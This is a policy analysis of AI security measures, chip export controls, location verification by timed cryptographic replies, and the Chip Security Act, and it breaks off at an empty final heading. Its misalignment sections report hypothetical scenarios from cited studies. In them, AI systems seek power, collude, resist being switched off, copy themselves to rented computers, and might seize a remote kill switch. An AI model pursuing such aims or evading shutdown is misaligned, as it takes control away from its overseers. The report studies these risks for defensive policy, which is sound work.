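# Security measures designed to serve both rivalry and misalignment futures

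## Two threats that security measures are asked to meet

Governments and companies restrict sales of the specialised chips needed to train large artificial intelligence (AI) models, guard finished models against theft, test them for dangerous abilities, and talk to other states about how to handle accidents. These measures respond to two fears. One is that a hostile state will get hold of a powerful AI system and use it. The other is that the system itself will pursue aims its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. A measure that a government adopts against a rival state may also help against misalignment, but it may just as well have no effect on misalignment or make it more likely.

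Both fears grow as AI systems become more capable. Most writing about them concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could perform any intellectual task a human can, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far outperform humans in every field. Experts disagree about when either will arrive and how well people will be able to control it, so policy analysts tend to consider several possible futures at once.

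### Scenario sets

A scenario set is a handful of contrasting stories about the future that differ in the values of a few shared uncertain variables. An analyst examines what the same policy does in each story. If the policy works only in the future its designers expected, the analyst can see this while the policy is still easy to change.

RAND, an American research organisation that advises policymakers, has a long tradition of this work. In assumption-based planning, one of its methods, an analyst lists the assumptions behind an existing plan, picks out those that could fail, and names signposts that would warn of the failure. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, drew on it to build eight AGI scenarios, which they revised after interviewing 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose the scenarios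 for the size of their consequences rather than their probability, and do not offer them as predictions. They built the set from two variables: how many actors lead AGI development, and whom the result strengthens.

| | AGI strengthens the United States | AGI strengthens its adversaries | AGI weakens both | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
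| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

A Canadian set of scenarios treats the controllability of AI as a separate variable. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the workshop's summary report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, combines three variables: how fast AI abilities grow (five trajectories), whether people can reliably control the systems (yes or no), and how many actors are at the frontier (many, two or one). The report selects five scenarios from the 30 possible combinations. On RAND's grid, loss of control is one of several routes to the outcome in which both powers grow weaker, so an analyst using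 only the grid could easily treat it as a special case.

Officials also act out scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants face a crisis for American national or economic security that also signals the approach of a future transformed by AI. A simulated National Security Advisor leads them through their options. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of these simulations. They are good at showing which policies officials would choose under pressure, but they cannot show whether those policies would work.

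### The rivalry picture

The rivalry picture covers scenarios in which the main danger is a hostile state gaining, stealing or misusing advanced AI. A clear example is "Cold War 2", in which the United States and China have rough economic and military parity. Each tries to deny the other chips and research, and neither feels able to let the other pull ahead, but both still end up with roughly equivalent AGI. Autonomous drones, submarines and cyber weapons raise the odds of an unintended clash, and the hostility leaves little room for the two governments to cooperate on safety.

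The Canadian workshop took the same rivalry further by considering two governments that each control an ASI. Participants worried most that a state might overestimate its own lead, or its rival's, and strike first. They also expected fights over chips and other inputs.

This picture leads to race-oriented measures, which a government adopts to gain or keep a lead over a rival state in AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends several. It says the US government should make sure that American resources and technology do not aid Chinese AI development, and should prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. But the report is cautious about the value of a lead, because a state that builds AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable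 cost, and could sometimes fail.

### The misalignment picture

In the misalignment picture, the main danger is an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and cannot easily correct. In "The AGI Coup", Pavel and colleagues describe a few well-resourced companies racing to deploy AGI in chip design, software engineering and AI research itself, while militaries come to depend on it. The companies' hasty methods give the systems both the inclination and the opportunity to seek power. The systems coordinate with one another and become so essential that even people who have noticed the misbehaviour cannot switch them off.

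The story depends on four assumptions, and the support for them is uneven. Some experimental evidence and theoretical results on power-seeking support the first, that capable systems can acquire unintended goals. The second, that human overseers may miss the problem, fits what psychologists know about automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's judgement, which grows stronger when decisions are fast or hard to check. The third is that AI systems can collude effectively. Pavel and colleagues could cite only early work on this, and they say they assume it on a greater scale than research has shown. The fourth is that such systems could overthrow a government. They do not try to explain how this would happen, and they call the possibility difficult to assess.

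Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe an extreme scenario, "Rogue ASI", in which one or more uncontrollable systems disempower or destroy humanity. They advise security officials to stop thinking of AI only as a tool that an enemy might hold, since in this scenario "the AI is the enemy". CNAS is more measured and lists large-scale misalignment or loss of control as one of five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China. The others are economic growth, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities and downstream political effects.

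### Both pictures can be true at once

Rivalry and misalignment can occur together, though a table of scenarios makes them look like alternatives. A rival state can be racing for AGI while the systems on both sides are misaligned, and a thief who copies a misaligned model gets its faults along with its abilities.

Pavel and colleagues come close to this position in their conclusion, writing that the technical challenge of alignment underlies all eight scenarios. Even their two good outcomes for the United States depend on it. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", policymakers and developers manage to keep AGI reliable, and in "The New '90s", success in alignment is one reason the United States comes out ahead. The Canadian authors say more bluntly that human control of ASI is highly unlikely on short timelines, and they included controllable ASI because some companies and policymakers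 are aiming for it.

The usual case for racing is that AGI or ASI would give its owner a decisive advantage over other great powers. But a technology strong enough to overwhelm a rival's armed forces would also be strong enough to threaten its owner if control failed, so a stronger case for racing also implies worse consequences from an accident.

Shared danger can also change what rivals want from each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race mathematically and finds that adding cumulative risks, including misuse, misalignment and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation. This is a result about a model, and the risks would presumably encourage cooperation only if both governments believed in them.

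### How a race-oriented measure can do harm

If misalignment is a live possibility, a measure that helps against a rival can do damage in four ways.

Protecting a model from competitors can also shut out outside scrutiny. Developers often let outsiders query a model through an application programming interface (API), and a competitor can use the answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect that leading developers may close the interface to their most advanced systems for this reason. Independent researchers who use the interface would then lose access too, leaving only the company's own staff to find hidden faults.

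Rivalry also reduces the time available for testing. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that this is already visible in the commercial sector. "Rogue ASI" centres on the same mechanism, in which cautious companies keep their systems contained and lose to competitors who skimp on control. Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in the same volume. She sees the danger in a long, murky period before AGI in which states misread each other, and a faster, more transparent race might shorten that period. She may be right about miscalculation between governments, but her argument doesn't address engineers' need for more time to find out what a model does when nobody is watching.

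Some race-oriented measures concentrate control in a few hands. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. A single programme could put one chain of command in charge of both the strongest model and the decision about whether it is safe. One participant in Ottawa observed that the riskiest scenarios were those with ASI in the fewest hands. Dispersal also has dangers. In RAND's "The Wild Frontier", AGI spreads to so many actors that safety standards apply unevenly or not at all. The harm from concentration therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone independent can check and overrule the people in charge.

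Finally, a measure can provoke the rival to hurry. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", the United States denies China advanced chips, which adds to Chinese fear of permanent decline, and Beijing considers seizing Taiwan before the gap becomes irreversible. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's reasoning before Pearl Harbor, but grant that China's nuclear weapons and its ties to the world economy might restrain it. A government that fearful also has strong reason to rush its own AI programme, with less patience for safety work. The fear need not be accurate, because leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose building deterrence on this reaction. Under their "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for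 unilateral dominance.

### How one measure can serve both pictures

Governments can adopt a dual-serving measure without deciding which danger to believe in, because it does better than inaction in both the rivalry and misalignment futures. It can do so in three ways.

In the simplest case, a measure counters both threats in the same way. A well-defended computer network is harder to break into, whether the intruder is a foreign intelligence service or an AI agent acting on its own. A participant in Ottawa compared preparation for rogue ASI to wheelchair ramps, which the law requires for wheelchair users but which also help people with prams or deliveries.

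Governments can later repurpose other measures. A device that reports a chip's location to an export-control agency does little about misalignment today. It could become useful in a world like RAND's "The Corked Bottle", in which a large AI malfunction damages critical infrastructure and frightens governments into a treaty that limits AGI development and opens data centres to international monitoring. In that scenario, verification is patchy, the United States and China both evade the treaty, and suspicion persists on all sides. Such a treaty would be easier to verify from the start if chips and data centres already had trustworthy means of inspection. But conversion is never automatic, because a state may not accept a tool that another state designed to police it.

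The remaining possibility is to add a second component that offsets the harm the first one does. Participants in Ottawa thought export controls were necessary in a contest between two state-controlled ASIs, but wanted them positioned carefully and combined with feedback mechanisms and information-sharing protocols between the rivals to prevent escalation. CNAS similarly advises denying China American technology while also calling for diplomatic channels with Beijing on AI. The weak point of such packages is political, because a government can adopt the restriction at once and postpone or drop the offsetting part.

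### Regret, no-regret and low-regret

Analysts compare measures across scenarios using regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given scenario than the best option would have done. If a government buys inspection equipment and no treaty ever comes, its regret is the wasted money. Its regret is much larger if it saves the money and then, after a disaster, enters treaty talks with no way to check anyone's data centres.

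Policy writers use the related terms "no-regret" and "low-regret" more loosely. A no-regret measure beats inaction in every scenario considered, and a low-regret measure has little downside if it proves unneeded. A no-regret measure can still leave regret in the analyst's sense if another option would have done better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum in the US Capitol that looked for "no-regrets" actions against misuse, proliferation and loss of control together. Cass-Beggs and da Mota apply the label to actions likely to be useful in most or all scenarios, which is a lower bar than every scenario. Their examples include better monitoring of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

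Cass-Beggs and da Mota contrast no-regret actions with "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one scenario, such as the ability to prevent the creation of ASI anywhere until there is enough evidence that people can control it. The conventional advice is to carry out the no-regret actions and only keep the bets ready. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that this is enough for AI, because its abilities may jump suddenly and the worst outcomes are extreme, so they suggest starting on both as soon as possible. They call their sorting preliminary, and it rests on judgement rather than on a score for each measure in each scenario.

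### Four questions for any measure

A label such as "no-regret" is only as good as the examination behind it. Four questions make that examination concrete:

1. What does the measure do against a rival state?
2. What does it do against a misaligned system?
3. Does it make either danger worse?
4. What must governments or companies add now for it to serve the second purpose later?

The third question is separate because a measure can pass the first two and still fail it. For instance, strict secrecy around a model may keep out foreign spies and make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere, yet leave nobody outside the company able to notice that the model is misaligned. The fourth question is about timing. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think AGI and ASI could be as little as one or two years away, and they want governments to develop the means of cooperation before they need them.

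## Checking where AI chips are

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia can import the chips legally and then send them on to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers and enforces export controls, has no reliable way to discover this, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Location verification, which means any method of establishing where a chip is, would give BIS a way to do so. An official could visit the chip, a company could certify its location, or a server could time how quickly the chip answers a signal. American lawmakers want location checks to help the United States compete with China, but how useful the checks are against misaligned AI depends on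 choices that Congress and chipmakers are making now.

### The evidence on smuggling

Smugglers hide what they do, so most public figures come from criminal cases. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a statement by the House select committee on China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that those indicted that month included a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes another case from that month, in which two Americans and a Chinese national allegedly plotted to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million.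 That is about $283,000 per chip, so the 600 may be servers that each hold several chips.

Prosecutors assigned these values to the goods in schemes they had discovered. The figures are allegations, may include chips that never reached China, and leave out undiscovered schemes.

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That assessment, too, counts only the diversion that has been found. The comparison with China's total capacity makes any leak look small, and it is little help in judging whether a few thousand of the best chips would matter to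 one leading Chinese developer. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, have disputed Nvidia's claim that it did not know of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the chip concerned. If these legal sales resumed, they could easily exceed the quantities in the smaller smuggling cases.

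A working location check would give a better measurement than any of these. Officials could query a random sample of exported chips and count how many failed to respond from their expected locations.

### How a timed reply limits distance

A GPS receiver can fix a position to within about three metres, but it is poor protection against smuggling. IAPS cites researchers who faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and others at the University of Texas who steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. The metal and radio interference in a data centre also tend to block satellite signals. Methods that infer a position from internet addresses, wifi networks or phone masts are no more secure, and one researcher defeated such a method for less than $120.

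IAPS prefers to time the chip's replies, because no equipment can make a signal travel faster than light. The check has four steps:

1. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge, typically a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key, a secret number stored inside the chip, and sends the result back.
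3. The landmark uses the matching public key to confirm that this particular chip produced the signature.
4. The landmark converts the time between sending and receiving into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms), roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so only half of the round-trip time counts towards the distance:

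maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in ms ÷ 2)

Suppose a company says its chip is in Singapore, and a landmark there receives a valid reply after 4 ms. The signal travelled for at most 2 ms each way, so the chip is within 400 km if the signal went by fibre. A smuggler might have a radio or satellite link that carries signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms, but the chip would still be within 600 km. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 ms by fibre and about 17 ms over a perfect link through empty space, so the chip cannot be there.

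It does not prove that the chip is in Singapore. Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km away and lies inside the circle. For export enforcement this hardly matters, because officials mainly need to know that the chip is outside China. Borders closer to the landmark are harder, as the same arithmetic shows for some pairs of places that IAPS mentions:

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Approximate distance | Reply must arrive within (fibre) | Reply must arrive within (vacuum) |
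|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdańsk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

Chips that are where their owners say they are will often miss the tighter limits. A slow reply is therefore only weak evidence of smuggling, though a fast one is strong evidence that the chip has not been smuggled. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path, and it waits in queues along the way. IAPS traced data from Moscow to New York through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, a journey of 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart. The chip also needs time to compute its signature, and every extra millisecond widens the circle by 100 km at fibre speed. When IAPS applied the vacuum figure to real network timings, it judged that perhaps more than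 half of the checks on correctly located chips would fail to confirm their location.

More landmarks narrow down the chip's location, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. A nearby landmark also gives a smaller circle than a distant one. IAPS cites recent methods with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are dense and well placed. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

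### What a smuggler can and cannot fake

A smuggler can delay a reply, but that makes the chip seem farther away, which doesn't help someone who wants a chip in Shenzhen to pass for one in Singapore. To make the chip seem closer, the reply would have to travel faster than light. A relay computer in Singapore could receive the challenge, but it would have to get the chip's signature from Shenzhen, a round trip of at least 17 ms. The chip can't sign its replies in advance either, because the number the landmark will send is unpredictable.

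This protection works when officials check whether a chip is near where it should be. It is weaker when they do not know where to look and try to estimate the chip's position from several landmarks, because the chip's owner can shift the estimate by delaying the replies to different landmarks by different amounts. IAPS considers this broader search an unsolved problem, but it thinks the narrower check that a chip is not in a forbidden country is probably worth adding as soon as possible.

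Both uses fail if somebody copies the private key. A computer in Singapore that held the key could sign every challenge within a few milliseconds while the chip worked in Shenzhen, and the landmark would detect no difference. The chipmaker therefore has to store the key where software cannot read it and a laboratory cannot easily extract it. The key also has to be in the part that does the computing, or a smuggler could remove the signing component and leave it in Singapore. Laboratory extraction is harder to prevent than software access, because a smuggler can keep the hardware for years and destroy several chips while learning how to open one. If each chip has its own key, extracting one key exposes only that chip, but a design flaw could expose a whole generation.

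Some schemes have a further weakness because they convert time into distance using typical delays on the public internet. A smuggler with dark fibre, a private optical cable free of other traffic, could beat those delays and make the chip seem closer than it is. A scheme that uses the vacuum speed of light avoids this weakness but leaves many honest chips unconfirmed.

The crudest way to evade a location check is to disconnect the chip from the landmark, so that it keeps computing but never replies. Officials would notice the missing reply only if they knew the chip existed and expected to hear from it, so IAPS recommends a central registry listing each chip's identifier, buyer and declared location. Officials could then trace a missing reply to the company that bought the chip. IAPS thinks this would make faking locations on a large scale impractical for almost anyone except a state.

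The security a location check needs depends on who might cheat, and IAPS sets out three levels. Basic protection is enough for American technology companies, which have a lot to lose if officials catch them. A shell company with foreign backing will spend a lot on cheating but still wants to stay hidden, so the check needs exceptionally secure hardware or software. Some states and intelligence agencies do not mind being discovered. Against them, and for verifying a treaty, IAPS says the system must be provably secure, a much higher standard than its inexpensive software version would meet.

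### Inspectors, cameras and certificates

A government can also check chips without timing anything. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could put in place within about a year. Avellar counts a method as useful if it makes cheating harder, even if a determined smuggler could still get round it.

On-site inspection is effective, but it is labour-intensive and expensive, and the owner has to let outsiders into the building. Avellar recommends saving it for high-risk exports. Inspectors can also be deceived. The Washington Examiner describes a case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. Dummy servers might fool someone who counts boxes and reads labels, but they could not produce a signature from a real chip's key.

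The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on the subject, lists "periodic" audits among its methods. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) objects that inspectors should come at random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, so that owners have no time to move anything. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound, because an owner who knows the date can bring in borrowed chips or remove forbidden ones before the inspectors arrive.

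Video inspection costs less. An auditor watches remotely and tells someone at the site where to point the camera. Avellar warns that owners can stage the scene or use AI to generate a false video feed. Generating false video will presumably get cheaper.

With certification, a company states that it still has all its chips. This is the least intrusive method, but its usefulness depends on how much control the company has over the chips. A cloud provider that owns, operates and repairs its own servers can know where its chips are, while a reseller can sign in good faith and be wrong. The Chip Security Act addresses this by accepting certificates only from American-headquartered companies, their subsidiaries or other entities that the Commerce Department considers reliable, and by asking for proof of continuous control over the chips, including during repair and disposal.

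| Method | Cost | Intrusion | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | High | What happens between visits; staged equipment |
| Video inspection | Moderate | Moderate | Staged or synthetic footage |
| Certification | Low | Low | A dishonest or ill-informed signatory |
| Timed reply | Low once running | Low | Chips in transit, in storage or offline; stolen keys |

The methods have different blind spots, so Avellar suggests using them in layers. Timed replies would run all the time, and an anomaly would trigger a video call or a visit. This arrangement also suits BIS, which has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar does not expect even that to close the gap. Private auditors could take on some of the work, but there is no system for accrediting them yet.

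None of these methods identifies who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, and every chip there would pass a location check. Avellar therefore lists separate checks on who owns each customer and what purpose it declares. The Commerce Department addressed such rentals with a rule on remote access in November 2026.

### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, brought the idea of timed replies to Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes his May 2025 plan for chips to contact a secure server whenever they went online. He also wanted to prevent chips from starting without a proper export licence. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House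 on 15 May with Foster and six others. The original text called for a "chip security mechanism" without listing acceptable methods. Later drafts added on-site audits and company certification, so the Commerce Department could meet the requirement without timed replies.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, after the Super Micro indictment. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast called the bill a matter of "winning the AI Arms Race". Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote that day, but the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0. The recorded count is the better evidence, and it indicates that the parties disagree little on the bill's aim.

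Huizenga then proposed adding the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. His text of 28 June 2026, U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets out this timetable:

| Deadline | What the Commerce Department must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose and on whether export rules could loosen for chips that have them |
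| 270 days after enactment | Publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year after enactment | Issue a final rule and require a mechanism on covered chips that companies export or move abroad |
| 2 years after enactment, then yearly for three years | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| Up to 2 years after completing an assessment | Require stronger mechanisms, if it considers them appropriate |

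The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo or to another destination that the department names. The text allows audits, certificates, "ping-based" verification (timed replies to a trusted landmark server), and any other method that gives significant confidence. The department may set requirements that vary by region and company. It may also record each chip's location and current user, which in effect permits the registry that IAPS recommends.

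The text does not direct anyone to impose a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop it from working outside an approved area. However, it does not ban kill switches, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. It also mandates no physical changes to hardware for location checks and does not apply to chips inside the United States. The department may waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if there is also a large supply of foreign chips that the rules do not cover. It must give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

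The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, but the Senate's version stalled. A scandal at Nvidia then gave the chip measures new momentum. The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, was already under investigation for suspected smuggling, though it says it complies with export law. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, the day the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies.

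On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Eastland reported in Bloomberg the next day that the text had undergone "minimal changes", according to people familiar with the talks. Negotiators had not yet released the final bill, and neither chamber had passed it. The June text is a good guide to the law Congress is likely to enact, but the deadlines and exceptions could still change. If the president signs the bill in December 2026 with the June timetable, the first requirement could take effect as late as December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

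### What the chip industry objects to

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him the opposite in technical discussions, with words to the effect of "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. His account has some independent support. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet uses a similar system to track its own AI chips across its data centres, and IAPS judged a software version feasible in the near future.

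Nvidia's own products have weakened the objection further. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, for Commerce Department audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server collects data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The tool adds attestation on the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper chips. Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by the chip about its identity or the code it runs.

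Nvidia can therefore track cooperative customers, but it is less clear whether it can catch a determined smuggler, because the company has given neither a start date nor the method the tool will use to establish location during audits. A customer who wants to hide a chip could leave the program off that server. The number of chips covered shows how widely the tool has spread, but not how well it resists cheating. The part of the industry's complaint that still holds is that the technology is "untested". A public trial in which hired experts tried to fake locations would address that far better than more assurances from either side.

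Security is a more serious worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that hackers who found a flaw in the mechanism could locate chips in sensitive government, military and business systems, or even disable them. The article criticized an earlier Senate bill that asked officials to study ways of modifying how exported chips work. The June text addresses part of this concern. It does not require a kill switch or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, and it requires the department to examine whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. An attacker could do much less with a program that only answers challenges than with one that can turn a chip off. But any database of chip locations would still attract spies, and the exemption for chips in the United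 States does not help American companies and allies that operate data centres abroad.

The official cost estimate is incomplete. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects BIS to need ten more employees and $12 million over 2026 to 2031. It puts the cost to private companies below the legal threshold of $214 million a year, but this covers mainly the duty to supply information on request. The estimate leaves out most of what a chipmaker would spend on the mechanisms themselves, because conditions attached to an export licence do not count as mandates under the relevant law. IAPS thinks a software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, which is trivial compared with the value of the chips. Hardware that protects keys against a well-equipped laboratory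 would cost more.

Companies also fear losing customers who do not want an American agency to know where their equipment is. IAPS stresses that its version would let owners prove an approximate location without opening their data centres to invasive monitoring. The Act's sponsors also offer something in return, since the department must consider looser export rules for chips with a location-checking mechanism. A firm in a country where licences now take months might welcome that. China also has objections, but they matter more for a treaty than for American exports.

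### Location checks against misaligned AI

In a rivalry future, timed replies make chip smuggling riskier and direct scarce investigators to suspicious buyers. The same checks do almost nothing by themselves against misalignment. A company can train a model with dangerous hidden aims in an approved building in an approved country, and every chip will reply on time. The checks would also miss the model later copying itself to rented computers elsewhere, because no chip moves.

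Location data could still matter in an emergency, because officials who wanted to stop a runaway system, or to confirm that everyone had paused a certain kind of training, would first need to know where the large clusters of chips are. IAPS suggests that location data could reveal such clusters and allow a rough estimate of the size of the models trained on them, but notes that this would require precision of a few kilometres, finer than CSET's best case of about 32 km. A registry of declared addresses would avoid this problem, because the timed reply would only have to support the declaration, and inspectors could visit the address to confirm it.

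The Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep such a record for chips abroad. The record would not cover chips in the United States, where American developers do much of their most advanced work. That gap makes sense for preventing smuggling to China, but it is a large omission for anyone worried about misaligned systems, which could as easily come from an American laboratory as from a foreign one. Congress could close the gap by asking owners of large domestic clusters to register them, without tracking every chip or restricting its use.

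Leaving out a kill switch is a more difficult choice. Under the Act, officials who found a runaway system could not turn off its chips remotely, and would have to rely on the operator or send people to cut the power. A remote switch would be quicker, but a foreign intelligence service or a misaligned AI system with strong hacking abilities could try to seize it. Foster says he will propose a stricter bill next year requiring every advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting. Such a licence could help in both rivalry and misalignment futures, but only if its controls held, since it would also be a single point of failure in both.

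Governments can add registers and landmark servers after the chips are in place, if the law changes later. Chips need secure keys from the start, because a chip that leaves the factory with a weak key will probably keep it for as long as the chip is in use. The Act does not require chipmakers to change their hardware for location checks. Software may be enough to catch ordinary smugglers in 2027, but if rival governments later wanted to rely on the same chips for a safety agreement, they would need keys that neither side could extract, in a design that both had been able to test.

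## Turning chip checks into verification of an international agreement

In July 2026 Avellar argued that the tools of export enforcement could later help monitor an international agreement on AI safety, and that enforcing export rules would let governments test them first. If that is right, location checks would serve both rivalry and misalignment futures, and Washington is already building them for its contest with China. But a treaty would demand much more of them, because export officials need to know whether a chip has reached China, while treaty inspectors would need to know what thousands of chips had computed over several months, in a country whose government might be helping to hide it.

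### What a cap on training would require

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run, the long computation that produces a model. The figure is illustrative, and any such cap is a rough measure of danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a cap as a stand-in because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write rules about safety itself.

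If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and the developer keeps it 40% busy, its daily work is:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

A run at the cap would take about 2.9 million chip-days, for example 30,000 chips working for 96 days. To be sure that nobody has gone over it, a verifier must know how many AI chips exist, where they are, what they compute, and whether anyone has undeclared chips. Location checks answer only part of this:

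| What the verifier must know | What location checks contribute | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | A count of exported chips, if officials keep a register | Chips made in China, older chips, chips inside the United States |
| Where the chips are | Good evidence for chips that reply | Chips that are offline or in storage |
| What the chips compute | Nothing | Everything |
| Whether undeclared chips exist | A warning when a registered chip stops replying | Chips that were never on a register |

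Avellar's check on a customer's declared purpose would reveal little more about what the chips compute, because it only compares that purpose with public records of the customer's business. It could expose a company that falsely claims to forecast weather, but not an AI developer training a larger model than it had declared.

Good location data can't make up for this gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a violator will choose the route where detection is least likely, so a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a secret data centre but a 10% chance of noticing a forbidden run in a declared one, a careful violator will use the declared data centre.

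Avellar's more modest claim, that export enforcement would be good practice for verifying a treaty, is easier to accept. A treaty body would need chip registers, landmark servers, auditors and a procedure for missing replies, and BIS would already have learned how to run them. The treaty body would still lack a way to establish what a chip or data centre is computing, known as workload verification.

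### Signed records from inside the chip

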